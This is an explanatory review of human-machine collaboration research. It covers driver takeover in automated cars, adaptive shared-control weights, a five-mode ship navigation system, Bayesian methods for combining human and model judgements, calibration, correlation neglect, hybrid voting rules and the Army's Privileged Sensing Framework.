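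Liang and colleagues hypothesize that results improve as drivers get more notice before taking over, then gradually get worse because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose experiments to measure this effect. The best amount of notice probably depends on the aim. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

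An adaptive budget can help only with limits the car recognises in advance. For those, it could give earlier notice to a driver who is holding a phone.

### Taking the wheel without knowing what is happening

Takeover time usually ends with the driver's first deliberate movement, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. By then, the driver may still not know what is in the next lane. Drivers who have been doing something else must rebuild their *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* identifies this delay as a safety risk.

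A quick takeover is not necessarily a safe one, as *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. The paper also notes that most studies report only averages. A better test records collisions, hard braking and how close the car came to other vehicles, as well as takeover time.

Keeping drivers partly involved may help them take back control. In a simulator experiment, *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) found that more frequent interruptions to the driver's other task led to better driving after a takeover. However, the interruptions also leave the driver with less free time.

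*Mode confusion* happens when a person believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. A driver might steer around a pothole without realising that this has switched off lane centring, then expect the car to follow the next bend. Even a driver who is fully aware of the road could make this mistake. Several remedies for rapid switching, such as separate thresholds or a dwell time, can make mode confusion more likely because the driver can't infer the mode from the road alone. The car should therefore show clearly which mode it is in and signal every change.

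### What should trigger a change

*Adaptive automation* changes how much the machine does during a task. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes an early version called "variable autonomy", in which software can change which subsystems the machine controls, who is responsible for what, and when the machine may override the person.

Switching control when the task enters a new phase is the most predictable option, because everyone can learn the rule in advance. A ship's crew, for example, can prepare to take over before the final approach to a berth. But the rule is based only on what the task normally needs, so the switch may come when a crew member is busy or after the sensors have already failed.

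The system can instead respond to the operator's state. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), heart rate, skin conductance and measures of workload can help estimate whether a driver is ready to take over. Liang and colleagues describe these physiological measures as still emerging, because movement and surrounding conditions disturb them. They consider steering sensors, pedal sensors and sensors that observe traffic better validated for predicting takeover time.

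Triggers based on the operator's state can also create the instability they are meant to prevent. Suppose the machine takes over whenever the operator's workload exceeds 70 out of 100. Workload then falls to 40, so the machine hands the task back, and workload rises above 70 again. Using separate thresholds for taking over and handing back doesn't solve this if each switch moves workload past both. The system needs to predict how a switch will change workload, or keep the machine in control until the demanding part of the task is over.

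Critical events, such as an obstacle or a sensor failure, justify a change even if the operator seems relaxed. They are better suited to switching control to the machine, as in emergency braking, than to a person. A system that must hand control to a person at such a moment should first slow down or stop if that is safe.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes choosing each change in control with its later effects in mind. The planner tracks who has the initiative and how responsive the person is likely to be. If the person's attention is declining, the planner might ask for confirmation to keep them involved, even though acting alone would be faster. The paper is short and leaves its proofs and experiments to a longer version, so it doesn't show that the idea works with real operators.

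### When the person and the machine adapt to each other

Blending can cause a form of mode confusion. Suppose the machine's command is 0 degrees and the person wants the vehicle to steer 6 degrees. With w = 0.25, the person must turn the joystick to 24 degrees. If w rises to 0.5 without the person noticing, the same input steers the vehicle 12 degrees, twice as far as intended. A person who corrects this by trial and error may find the right input just as the weight changes again. Haptic shared control reduces the problem because the person can feel the motor.

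It gets worse if the machine is also adapting to the person. Imagine a rule that trusts people less the further their command is from its own:

w = 1 − (difference in degrees) / 40, with a minimum of 0

The person turns the joystick far enough to get the angle they want at the current weight. Both this behavior and the rule seem reasonable. Starting from w = 0.5, a person who wants 6 degrees turns the joystick to 12. The rule then raises w to 0.7, so the person turns the joystick less, and w settles at 0.82.

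Now suppose the person wants 12 degrees. They turn the joystick to 24, and w falls to 0.4. They turn it to 30, and w falls to 0.25. At 48 degrees, they have no control left. Under this rule, the person loses control whenever they want more than 10 degrees, which is when they need the largest corrections. A test that held either the weight or the person's input constant would not have revealed the problem.

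People's reliance on a machine also changes over longer periods. Abbass and colleagues describe experiments in which people at first tended to trust an automated aid too much. After using it, they relied on it too little, even when it performed better than they did. They stopped under-using it when they got continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own. A system that sets its blending weight from a person's early behaviour may therefore suit them badly later.

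To limit these effects, a designer can display the current weight and keep it fixed while the person makes a correction. The machine can also adapt much more slowly than the person, for instance by updating its rule only between tasks. It will then take longer to learn what the person needs, but the person will have a stable system to learn. Trials should last long enough for both to adapt and should record the weight and the person's input together.

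### A ship with five modes

*Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for navigating a channel and mooring that combines many of these ideas. It was tested on a workboat with 24 sensor channels. The system has five modes: information only, recommendation, supervised automatic action, protective intervention and manual takeover. The modes are ordered roughly from routine to cautious, not from human to machine control, since the person has control in the first and last.

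The choice depends on the risk of an accident and on whether the system can trust its own sensors. The software calculates an upper bound on its position error. In the channel, this must stay below 2 metres. During final docking, the position relative to the berth must be accurate to within half a metre. The main rules are:

| Estimated risk | Reliable sensing | Degraded sensing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Supervised automatic action | Less autonomy |
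| Moderate | Recommendation or supervised correction | Less autonomy |
| High | Protective intervention, such as slowing down | Manual takeover, with the boat held safely |

This table covers a case that many confidence-based weights miss. If the sensors are unreliable, a low risk estimate may be wrong, so the machine shouldn't continue just because the estimate is low.

Kondratyev and colleagues also write the choice as a cost function. With their suggested weights, and in simplified notation, the system picks the mode A with the lowest value of:

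0.5 × risk(A) + 0.3 × sensing risk + 0.1 × workload(A) + 0.1 × switching cost(A)

Suppose the system is recommending actions to the operator, with a risk of 0.50 and a workload of 0.6. Supervised automatic action would reduce these to 0.40 and 0.3, but switching to it adds a penalty of 1. Leaving out sensing risk, the weighted total is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31 for staying and 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.33 for switching. The system chooses the lower total, so it stays in its current mode, but it would switch if there were no penalty.

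The sensing risk doesn't affect this choice because the published formula gives it the same value for every mode, which raises all the costs equally. The system still restricts autonomy when sensing is poor, because it runs on a table of rules rather than the formula. Anyone building from the formula alone would need to make the sensing term larger for modes that rely more on the sensors.

The suggested dwell time is two decision points. The system moves to a more cautious mode after one decision point with worse conditions, but returns only after two with better conditions. An emergency can override the dwell time. Similarly, the system confirms that a sensor is faulty after three consecutive failed checks, and the sensor must then pass five before the system uses it again. These rules make the system switch to caution faster than it switches back, which is sensible if a missed danger does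 more harm than an unnecessary delay.

### What the ship trials tested

The trials consisted of 40 runs over five days, with deliberate sensor faults in 16 of them. Kondratyev and colleagues analysed 480 decision points. The system was recommending actions at 210 of these, acting automatically under supervision at 192 and intervening protectively at 30. At the other 48, the operator had control, as the researchers had planned for those runs. The system never entered its information-only mode.

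The system switched modes 32 times, always in runs with a fault. This averages two switches per faulty run, as expected if the mode changed when the fault began and changed back when it ended. A sensor that repeatedly failed and recovered would be a much harder and better test of whether the dwell rule prevents rapid switching.

Two operators responded to 16 events in an average of 4.8 seconds. They accepted 14 recommendations, including two to take over manually, and overrode the remaining two. The log contains no unsafe automatic actions. All 260 alerts were judged correct, but nobody could assess the 220 decision points without an alert, so the trials don't show how many dangers the system missed. In one run with a failed satellite signal, the position error reached 1.66 metres and exceeded the software's calculated bound. The error was still below the 2-metre limit, but the choice of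 mode depends on the calculated bound being right.

Kondratyev and colleagues describe the cost weights and dwell settings as initial values for use until someone fits a policy to recorded data. They say they can't recover the exact policy weights used in the trials from the data they analysed. The results therefore show that a system of this kind ran on a real boat, but they don't validate the published numbers. It is also unclear how a dwell time of two decision points compares with a person's takeover time, because the researchers can't convert decision points into seconds from the data.

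The trials didn't compare the adaptive rules with a fixed policy under the same conditions, or measure whether operators knew which mode was active. Kondratyev and colleagues propose replaying the recorded sensor data with fixed policies. A replay could show how often each policy would switch and whether it would have chosen a safer mode. The researchers would have to run the policies with people at the controls to find out whether operators would notice those switches and respond in time.

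## Combining two judgements into one answer

Averaging two safe steering commands can produce an unsafe one, but averaging two estimates of the same number doesn't have this problem. The benefit of blending estimates depends on how large the human's and the AI's errors are and how often both err in the same direction.

### Two estimates of one number

Suppose a person and a machine each estimate how many days a repair will take. Both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many repairs. (If either had a constant bias, the designer could subtract it first.) The standard deviations of their errors are σ_h for the person and σ_m for the machine, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the person's estimate has weight w, the error of the blend is w times the person's error plus 1 − w times the machine's. Its variance is therefore:

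variance = w²σ_h² + (1 − w)²σ_m² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_hσ_m

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (σ_m² − ρσ_hσ_m) / (σ_h² + σ_m² − 2ρσ_hσ_m)

If σ_h is 2 days, σ_m is 1 day and the errors are independent, then w = 1/5, so the machine's weight is 0.8. With a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0. The machine's weight is then 1, and blending gains nothing:

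| Correlation of errors | Person's weight | Machine's weight | Typical error of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.89 days |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.97 days |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 days |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 days |

The weight in the last row is negative because the person and the machine make much the same mistakes, and the person's are larger. A human estimate above the machine's is therefore a sign that both are too high, and the best answer is slightly below the machine's. A negative weight helps only if the designer knows the correlation accurately, so it is usually safer to keep w between 0 and 1. With that limit, the less accurate party improves the answer only if ρ is below the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.5 here.

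Blending with a bad weight can be worse than not blending. A simple average of the two independent estimates has a typical error of 1.12 days, compared with 1 day for the machine alone. If the designer assumes independence and sets w to 0.2 when the correlation is really 0.5, the error is 1.06 days. To estimate the correlation, the designer needs past cases with known outcomes in which each party answered without seeing the other's.

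Shared errors can make even a large panel nearly useless. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes 15 experts who predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real trial. They were right 48.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, but their votes were strongly correlated, at 0.54. By the usual formula, 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54), their votes were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. A panel of language models had the same problem, and its 16 votes were equivalent to about two. Adding the models to the experts would not have helped much, because both relied on the same mistaken ideas about what makes a page successful.

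### A label and a set of probabilities

Many judgements are choices between categories, which can't be averaged. If a person answers "dog" and a model outputs "bear", a weighted vote picks the answer with the larger weight. With fixed weights, the vote always gives the same one's answer, so it can never be more accurate than the better of the two.

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, get around this by using the model's probabilities as well as its top choice. The person gives only a label. The software looks up how often this person gives that label for each true category, in a table called a *confusion matrix*. It then applies Bayes' rule:

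probability of category j ∝ P(person says i, if the truth is j) × model's probability of j

The sign ∝ means that the software divides the products by their total so they add up to 1. The rule assumes that once the true category is fixed, the person's label and the model's probabilities are independent. It also needs calibrated probabilities from the model, so Kerrigan and colleagues first correct the model's overconfidence.

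Suppose a person choosing between two categories, A and B, is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever category is correct. The person says A, while the model gives B a probability of 0.7. Multiplying the person's and model's figures for each category gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for A and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for B, so the combined answer is A, with a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. If the model had given B a probability of 0.9, the products would have been 0.08 for A and 0.18 for B, and the answer would have been B.

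The combined label is therefore always that of whichever party is more reliable on that case. When the two disagree, it is the person's label if the model's confidence is below 0.8 and the model's if it is above. A perfect selection rule, which picked the more reliable party each time, would give the same labels and save work, since nobody would need to ask the person when the model was more than 80 per cent sure. (If the person is better at recognising A than B, the comparison has to use the reliability of the particular label they gave.) Blending still gives a better probability. If the person says A, the probability of A is 0.90 when the model is 70 per cent sure of A, and 0.63 when it is 70 per cent sure of B.

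With three categories, blending can produce a label that selection can't. Suppose an animal in a photograph is a wolf, a fox or a husky. The person says "wolf", which they do for 60 per cent of wolves, 5 per cent of foxes and 35 per cent of huskies:

| | Model's probability | Chance that the person says "wolf" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wolf | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.36 |
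| B: fox | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| C: husky | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.1400 | 0.55 |

The model's first choice is the fox and the person's is the wolf, but the combined answer is the husky. The person's label is strong evidence against a fox but only weak evidence against a husky, and the model's output makes a wolf unlikely. Even the best rule for selecting one of their two first choices could only choose between a 36 per cent and a 9 per cent chance of being right.

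Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that online workers had labelled. One worker's label was combined with one model's probabilities for each image. The error rates were:

| | Person | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday images (CIFAR-10H) | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| Noisy photographs (ImageNet-16H) | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

This is complementarity on both sets, although the model was less accurate than the person. Ten images with known answers were enough for the method to beat both the person and the model. A confusion matrix for ten categories has 100 entries, too many to estimate from so few images, so the software starts from a guess that most of the person's labels are right and adjusts it. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the model's probabilities with its top choices, the combination brought no improvement on the small images.

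The model's confidence matters as well as its accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues sharpened or flattened a model's probabilities without changing its top choices. The combination made about as many errors as the model alone when the model was very overconfident, and about as many as the person alone when the model was very underconfident.

Other methods don't assume that the sources are independent. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) adds a term for the correlation between the sources' probabilities and includes independent combination as a special case. The method needs probabilities from every source, but people often give only a label.

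### What happens to calibration

A combined probability of 0.9 is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that predictions given that probability are correct about 90% of the time. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked whether combining a calibrated person with a calibrated model produces calibrated predictions. They found that the combination can keep the model's calibration but generally loses the person's.

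Calibration can be defined relative to how a judge groups cases. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of all days. A better forecaster separates the days by air pressure and is right about the frequency of rain in each group. A forecaster who can do this with finer groups knows more about the weather. The model and the person may group the same cases differently.

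Suppose a doctor privately sorts skin lesions into two equally large groups. In one, 90 per cent are melanomas, and in the other 60 per cent are. The doctor knows this, and says "melanoma" for 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. The software receives the same word for lesions from either group. If the model's output doesn't distinguish the groups either, the software can at best report the average for all the lesions that the doctor calls melanoma, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. This is right overall, but too low for the first group and too high for the second.

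Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens even to the best possible combination of a label and the model's probabilities, unless the model's output already reveals what the doctor's groups would add. A confusion matrix doesn't help, because it also averages over the groups. The software receives all of the model's probabilities, so the best possible combination stays calibrated for the model's groups. Kerrigan and colleagues' rule does too, if the independence assumption holds.

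In a simulation, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was zero within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, it was 0.09 when the person and the model saw related information and 0.14 when they saw independent information. One remedy is to ask the person for several answers, whose frequencies would gradually reveal the missing probability. Another is to calibrate the model separately within the person's groups. A designer could also ask the person how confident they are, or try to estimate their confidence from reaction time or brain activity.

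The independence assumption causes a second problem, which gets worse as the model gets better. In the two-category example, agreement raised the probability of A from 0.70 to 0.90. Suppose the model has extracted all the relevant information from the image, and the person has seen only the same image. The person's label then adds no information, so the right probability is still 0.70, but the rule counts the image twice and gives 0.90. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the rule can't be ideally calibrated in this situation if the person does better than random guessing. A combining rule trained on pairs of human and machine answers could learn to ignore the person in this situation.

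They tested this by making a model more or less calibrated and combining each version with human labels for the noisy photographs Kerrigan and colleagues had used. The best-calibrated model never gave the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues found that calibration generally helped, so this result isn't a reason to skip it, but the best setting may be one that offsets some of the double-counting.

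Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image model's judgements of skin lesions with those of simulated people, and the result depended on what information the simulated person had. The best-calibrated image model gave the best combination when the simulated person had only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated person was a copy of the image model, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. Combining judgements is therefore most promising when the person has information the model lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this same information makes it harder to delegate cases, because the rule that assigns them lacks it too.

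### Learning the weight from the machine's record

A designer rarely knows either party's error rate at the start, and the rates may change. Software can keep a running count of right and wrong answers and recalculate the weight after each outcome, but it is hard to decide how much old results should count. If a model was right in 90 of its first 100 cases and 5 of its next 10, its overall record is 86 per cent but its recent record is 50 per cent. A weight based on recent cases reflects a real decline sooner, but it also shifts with bad luck. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) deals with this by letting each judge's confusion matrix change over time.

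In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) update a simpler rule for tasks where the answer is a shortlist. For example, a doctor proposes some possible diagnoses, and the software edits the list using two thresholds. It might remove a listed diagnosis if the model gives it a probability below 0.05, and add an unlisted one if the model gives it more than 0.25. A diagnosis with a probability between those thresholds is therefore included only if the doctor proposed it.

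The software updates one of the thresholds whenever the true diagnosis becomes known. Suppose the aim is to remove a correct suggestion at most 5 per cent of the time. The removal threshold falls by 0.0095 after each such mistake and rises by 0.0005 after each correct suggestion that stays on the list. These changes cancel out when mistakes happen 5 per cent of the time. The method makes no assumption about how cases arrive, so it still works if doctors change their lists as they learn what the software tends to add. But it needs the true diagnosis after every case, which a hospital may not get for months.

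Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, describes a more elaborate policy for organisations. It blends an AI system's recommendation, such as how much to invest in shares, with one from an established process that the organisation trusts. The weight depends on the AI's past reliability and on a risk measure:

risk = uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × expected loss

Suppose the market is either calm or in crisis, and the organisation has steadily put the chance of a crisis at 20 per cent. If the loss is 1 in a crisis and 0 in calm, the risk is 0.14. Each state has a 90 per cent chance of lasting until the next period, so the chance of a crisis before any new evidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. The AI's latest reading of the news then favours a crisis by 70 to 30, and Bayes' rule gives 0.26 × 0.7 / (0.26 × 0.7 + 0.74 × 0.3) = 45 per cent. The risk rises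 to 0.52 because the organisation is less certain, its belief has just moved and the expected loss is higher.

The policy sets the AI's weight by comparing the expected gain from the AI's advice with several penalties. One penalty is the risk multiplied by the AI's weight, and another grows with the square of the distance from the trusted recommendation. With only these two penalties, an expected gain of 0.8 and convenient units, the best weight for the AI is 0.8 minus the risk. This weight falls from 0.66 to 0.28 after the news. The full policy also accounts for later periods and the penalty for intervening, and is limited to a short list of weights. The AI's stated confidence has no effect unless the evidence changes too.

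Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The average annual growth was:

| | Trusted process alone | AI alone | Adaptive blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad AI | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| AI that fails partway through | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| AI that improves | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" AI | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy is useful as insurance. When the AI failed partway through, the largest fall from a peak was 12.5 per cent with the blend and 34.8 per cent with the AI alone. But the trusted process did about as well without any AI, and when the AI was good, the policy's caution reduced growth by almost 3 percentage points a year.

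Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold. The policy scored highest in three of four conditions, but a rule that shrank the AI's weight won when the AI was always poor. However, the score penalised giving weight to the AI when risk was high, which is much what the policy was built to avoid. When ranked only on return for the risk taken, the policy tied with the confidence threshold.

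In a replay of real market data, as Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's average weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return for the risk taken, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents the replay as a test of how the policy sets the weight, not of how well it invests. Even so, a rule can respond to the AI's record as designed and still make decisions worse.

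### When people do the weighting

Most organisations skip the formula and give the person the machine's answer as advice. Researchers can estimate how much weight people give the advice by measuring how far they move towards it. If someone first forecasts 600 applications for a grant, sees advice of 500 and settles on 540, they have moved 60% of the way to the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.6.

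Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts numbers like this. The advice came with one of three labels: the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance. The average weights that best fitted people's forecasts were:

| Advice shown | Own first forecast | City's AI | Personal AI | Human expert |
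|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's AI | 0.35 | 0.65 | | |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | | 0.55 | |
| Human expert | 0.45 | | | 0.55 |
| Both AI systems | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 | |

The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these figures don't show that people prefer the city's AI. Averaging each person's adjustments separately reverses the order, giving weights of 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. The first method gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the person's forecast, so people may have moved proportionally further in those rounds.

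In the rounds with these weights, the average error fell from 69.4 before the advice to 45.6 after it. But people kept giving weight to their own first forecast even when the advice alone was enough to get the right answer. In one part of the experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri set the city's advice so that its error exactly cancelled that of the personal AI. If the true number was 500 and the personal AI said 560, the city's AI said 440. Averaging the two would give exactly 500, but with the weights in the last row, someone who first guessed 600 would end up at about 530. People's average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the city's advice was left unadjusted, and this difference could be due to chance.

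Advice also can't affect an answer if nobody looks at it. When people had to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds. With a ten-character code, this fell to 25 per cent, partly because many ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 people never obtained it in the rounds that required a code.

Doctors also use advice selectively. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's suggestion and then decided again. Each corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, but they also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. The net benefit depends on how many diagnoses were wrong to begin with. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time and corrects 40 per cent of the mistakes gains 4 percentage points, but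 abandoning 1 in 22 correct diagnoses would cancel that gain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who weigh advice often treat related opinions as independent, as some formulas do. This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. For example, a doctor may see a shadow on a scan, suspect cancer, and feel much surer when the model also indicates cancer, although both judgements are based on the same shadow. In experiments published in 2017, Enke and Zimmermann showed that people treated overlapping reports as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

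Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled how correlation neglect affects decisions as machines improve. In their model, some facts are available only to the person, some only to the machine and some to both. The machine's advice helps by adding facts the person lacks, but it does harm when the person counts the shared facts twice. If the harm outweighs the benefit, an informative machine makes the person's decisions worse.

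The formula for numerical estimates can illustrate this. Suppose the person's typical error is 1, the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the person chooses the weights that would be best if the errors were independent:

| Machine's typical error | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with the machine's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

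Combining the person's answer with the weak machine's makes it slightly worse, and combining it with the equally good machine's improves it. The best machine should decide alone. The person is also overconfident, and in the first row would expect an error of 0.89.

Amin and colleagues find the same sequence when the person and the machine share a moderate amount of information. If they share little, advice helps from the start. If they share a lot, advice is never the best option, and the organisation should switch directly from the person alone to the machine alone once the machine is good enough. They conclude that a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone in all three cases, but this assumes that people never get better at using its advice. Someone who knew the correlation would never do worse with the advice than without it, because they could always give it a weight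 of zero.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Amin and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others in which showing AI predictions to radiologists made their diagnoses worse in some situations. Amin and colleagues' paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much information radiologists and models share.

### Voting with people and models

One way to avoid this problem is to collect the answers separately and combine them with a rule. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple rule of this kind. A person and a model each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The rule needs no weights or past data, and at least one person always backs the final answer.

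Suppose each person is right 80 per cent of the time, the model is right 85 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent. The first person and the model are both right in 0.8 × 0.85 = 68 per cent of cases. They disagree in 29 per cent, and the second person settles 80 per cent of those correctly, which adds 23.2 percentage points. The total is 91.2 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for a majority vote of three people. The rule also needs an average of 1.29 human answers per case, while a majority vote needs 2.32 even if the third person votes only to break a tie.

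With these people, the rule beats the model alone only if the model's accuracy is below about 94 per cent. Above that, the second person wrongly overrules the model too often. Correlated errors narrow the range further. Berger and colleagues find that the rule can't beat both the majority vote and the model if people and models make nearly the same decisions. The rule does best when people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble the model's. Earlier studies suggest this is usual.

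Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing sets of human and machine decisions, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrests. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. These results were calculated from previously recorded answers. In a real clinic, the second doctor would know that the first doctor and the model had disagreed, which might change their decision.

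To compare voting with advice directly, researchers need people's answers both with and without the machine's help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which argues for combining independent answers, uses a colonoscopy experiment that recorded both. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of lesions on their own and then, at least two weeks later, diagnosed them again with advice from an AI system that was right 79 per cent of the time. Researchers can combine the unaided answers with the AI's in a vote and compare the result with the same doctors' aided answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) also uses this experiment, as one of seven clinical cases in which doctors answered before seeing any advice.

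Giving people AI help first and then taking a majority vote may also work. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a cancer-diagnosis experiment, people working without AI were right 67.8 per cent of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5 per cent, compared with the 75.6 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. When people had AI help during the diagnosis, a score for shared errors fell from 47 to 26 and voting improved accuracy by more, although advice from a single AI system might have been expected to make their errors more alike. The AI may have corrected mistakes that nearly everyone made, leaving more individual ones. But if the AI also voted, its evidence would count twice, through the people it had advised and through its own vote.

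## Weighting people by measured confidence and attention

A confusion matrix is based on a person's past answers, so it doesn't reflect whether the person is fresh or has been watching a screen for three hours. Some systems try to measure how reliable a person is at a given moment, using brain signals, reaction time or stated confidence, and weight the person's answers accordingly.

Weighting people by measured attention can help only if the measurement is accurate enough. Suppose a person's typical error is 1 when alert and 3 when tired, each half of the time, and a machine's is always 2. If the errors are independent, the person's best weight is 0.80 when alert and 0.31 when tired. Switching between these weights gives a typical error of 1.34, compared with 1.49 for the best fixed weight. But if the system chooses between the two weights at random, the error rises to 1.70. The system has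 to identify the person's state correctly about 80 per cent of the time to match the fixed weight. A designer who knows how often the measure is wrong can move the two weights closer together, which reduces both the risk and the benefit.

### The Privileged Sensing Framework

*The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018), from a team led by the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes a general version of this idea. The system "privileges" some information over the rest, depending on the task, the goal and the characteristics of each person or machine. For example, it might give an image analyst's judgment a high weight when the task is to find something unusual, but a lower weight after the analyst has worked for an hour or when speed matters most.

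According to the laboratory's press release, *New study challenges long-accepted views on human-autonomy interaction* (2017), the framework treats the human as "a special class of sensor" rather than as the absolute commander. Amar Marathe, one of the researchers, said designers often use people as a failsafe because they adapt well, but fatigue and lapses of attention cause even skilled people to make mistakes. He also said the human remains a central authority, while the system can detect and mitigate human decisions that would lead to catastrophe. These two aims conflict when a person disagrees with the system's assessment of them, because someone has to decide whether that person can restore the weight given to their own input.

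In the team's simulations, the framework had higher accuracy and throughput. But in a simulation, the researchers choose how a person's reliability varies and how well the system can measure it. The results can show that the weighting works when the measurements are good, but not that any sensor provides such measurements. The laboratory left further testing in experimental systems for later, and Marathe estimated that a general framework was about 20 years away.

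### Finding objects at five images a second

The laboratory had already tried combining real human responses with computer vision. In *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment in which 18 people looked for chairs, containers, doors, posters or stairs in images shown at five per second. They pressed a button when they saw a target, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (*electroencephalography*, or EEG). These signals provided evidence about what the person had seen, whereas those in the brain-driven robot arm described earlier were commands.

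At this speed, a press usually came two to five images after the one that caused it. The software therefore scored each image shown in the second before a press by how closely the time between the image and the press matched the median reaction time. Three other programs, called classifiers, scored the EEG response to each image. Four vision programs separately analysed the same images and drew boxes around possible targets. The human responses could indicate only whether an image contained a target, not where it was.

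### From a score to a belief

Marathe and colleagues combined these scores using *dynamic belief fusion*, which divides each source's support between "target", "not target" and "undecided". Suppose a vision program gives a box a score of 0.8. In validation images with known answers, boxes scoring at least 0.8 included 60 per cent of the real targets (a *recall* of 0.6), and 40 per cent of those boxes were correct (a *precision* of 0.4).

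The support for "target" is the precision, 0.40. To divide the other 0.60, the method assumes that the best possible detector would have a precision of 1 − rⁿ, where r is the recall and n is a constant chosen by testing. With a recall of 0.6 and n = 2, this is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The best detector would still be wrong 36 per cent of the time, so the support for "not target" is 0.36. The difference between the two detectors' precision, 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24, is assigned to "undecided".

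Now suppose that the button press has a recall of 0.3 and a precision of 0.7 at its score. The two sources and their combination are:

| | Target | Not target | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision program | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Button press | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Combined | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The last row comes from *Dempster's rule*, which multiplies every entry for one source by every entry for the other. A pair supports "target" if both entries are "target", or if one is "target" and the other "undecided". This gives 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.21 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.53. The same calculation gives 0.13 for "not target", and the two "undecided" entries give 0.05. The rule discards the remaining 0.29, which comes from contradictory pairs, and divides the other totals by 0.71 so that they add up to 1. The final score of 0.57 is the rescaled support for "target" minus that for "not target".

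The method is "dynamic" because the support changes with each score, but the precision and recall figures stay fixed after validation. If a person gets tired halfway through, the same button-press score still counts as much as it did before.

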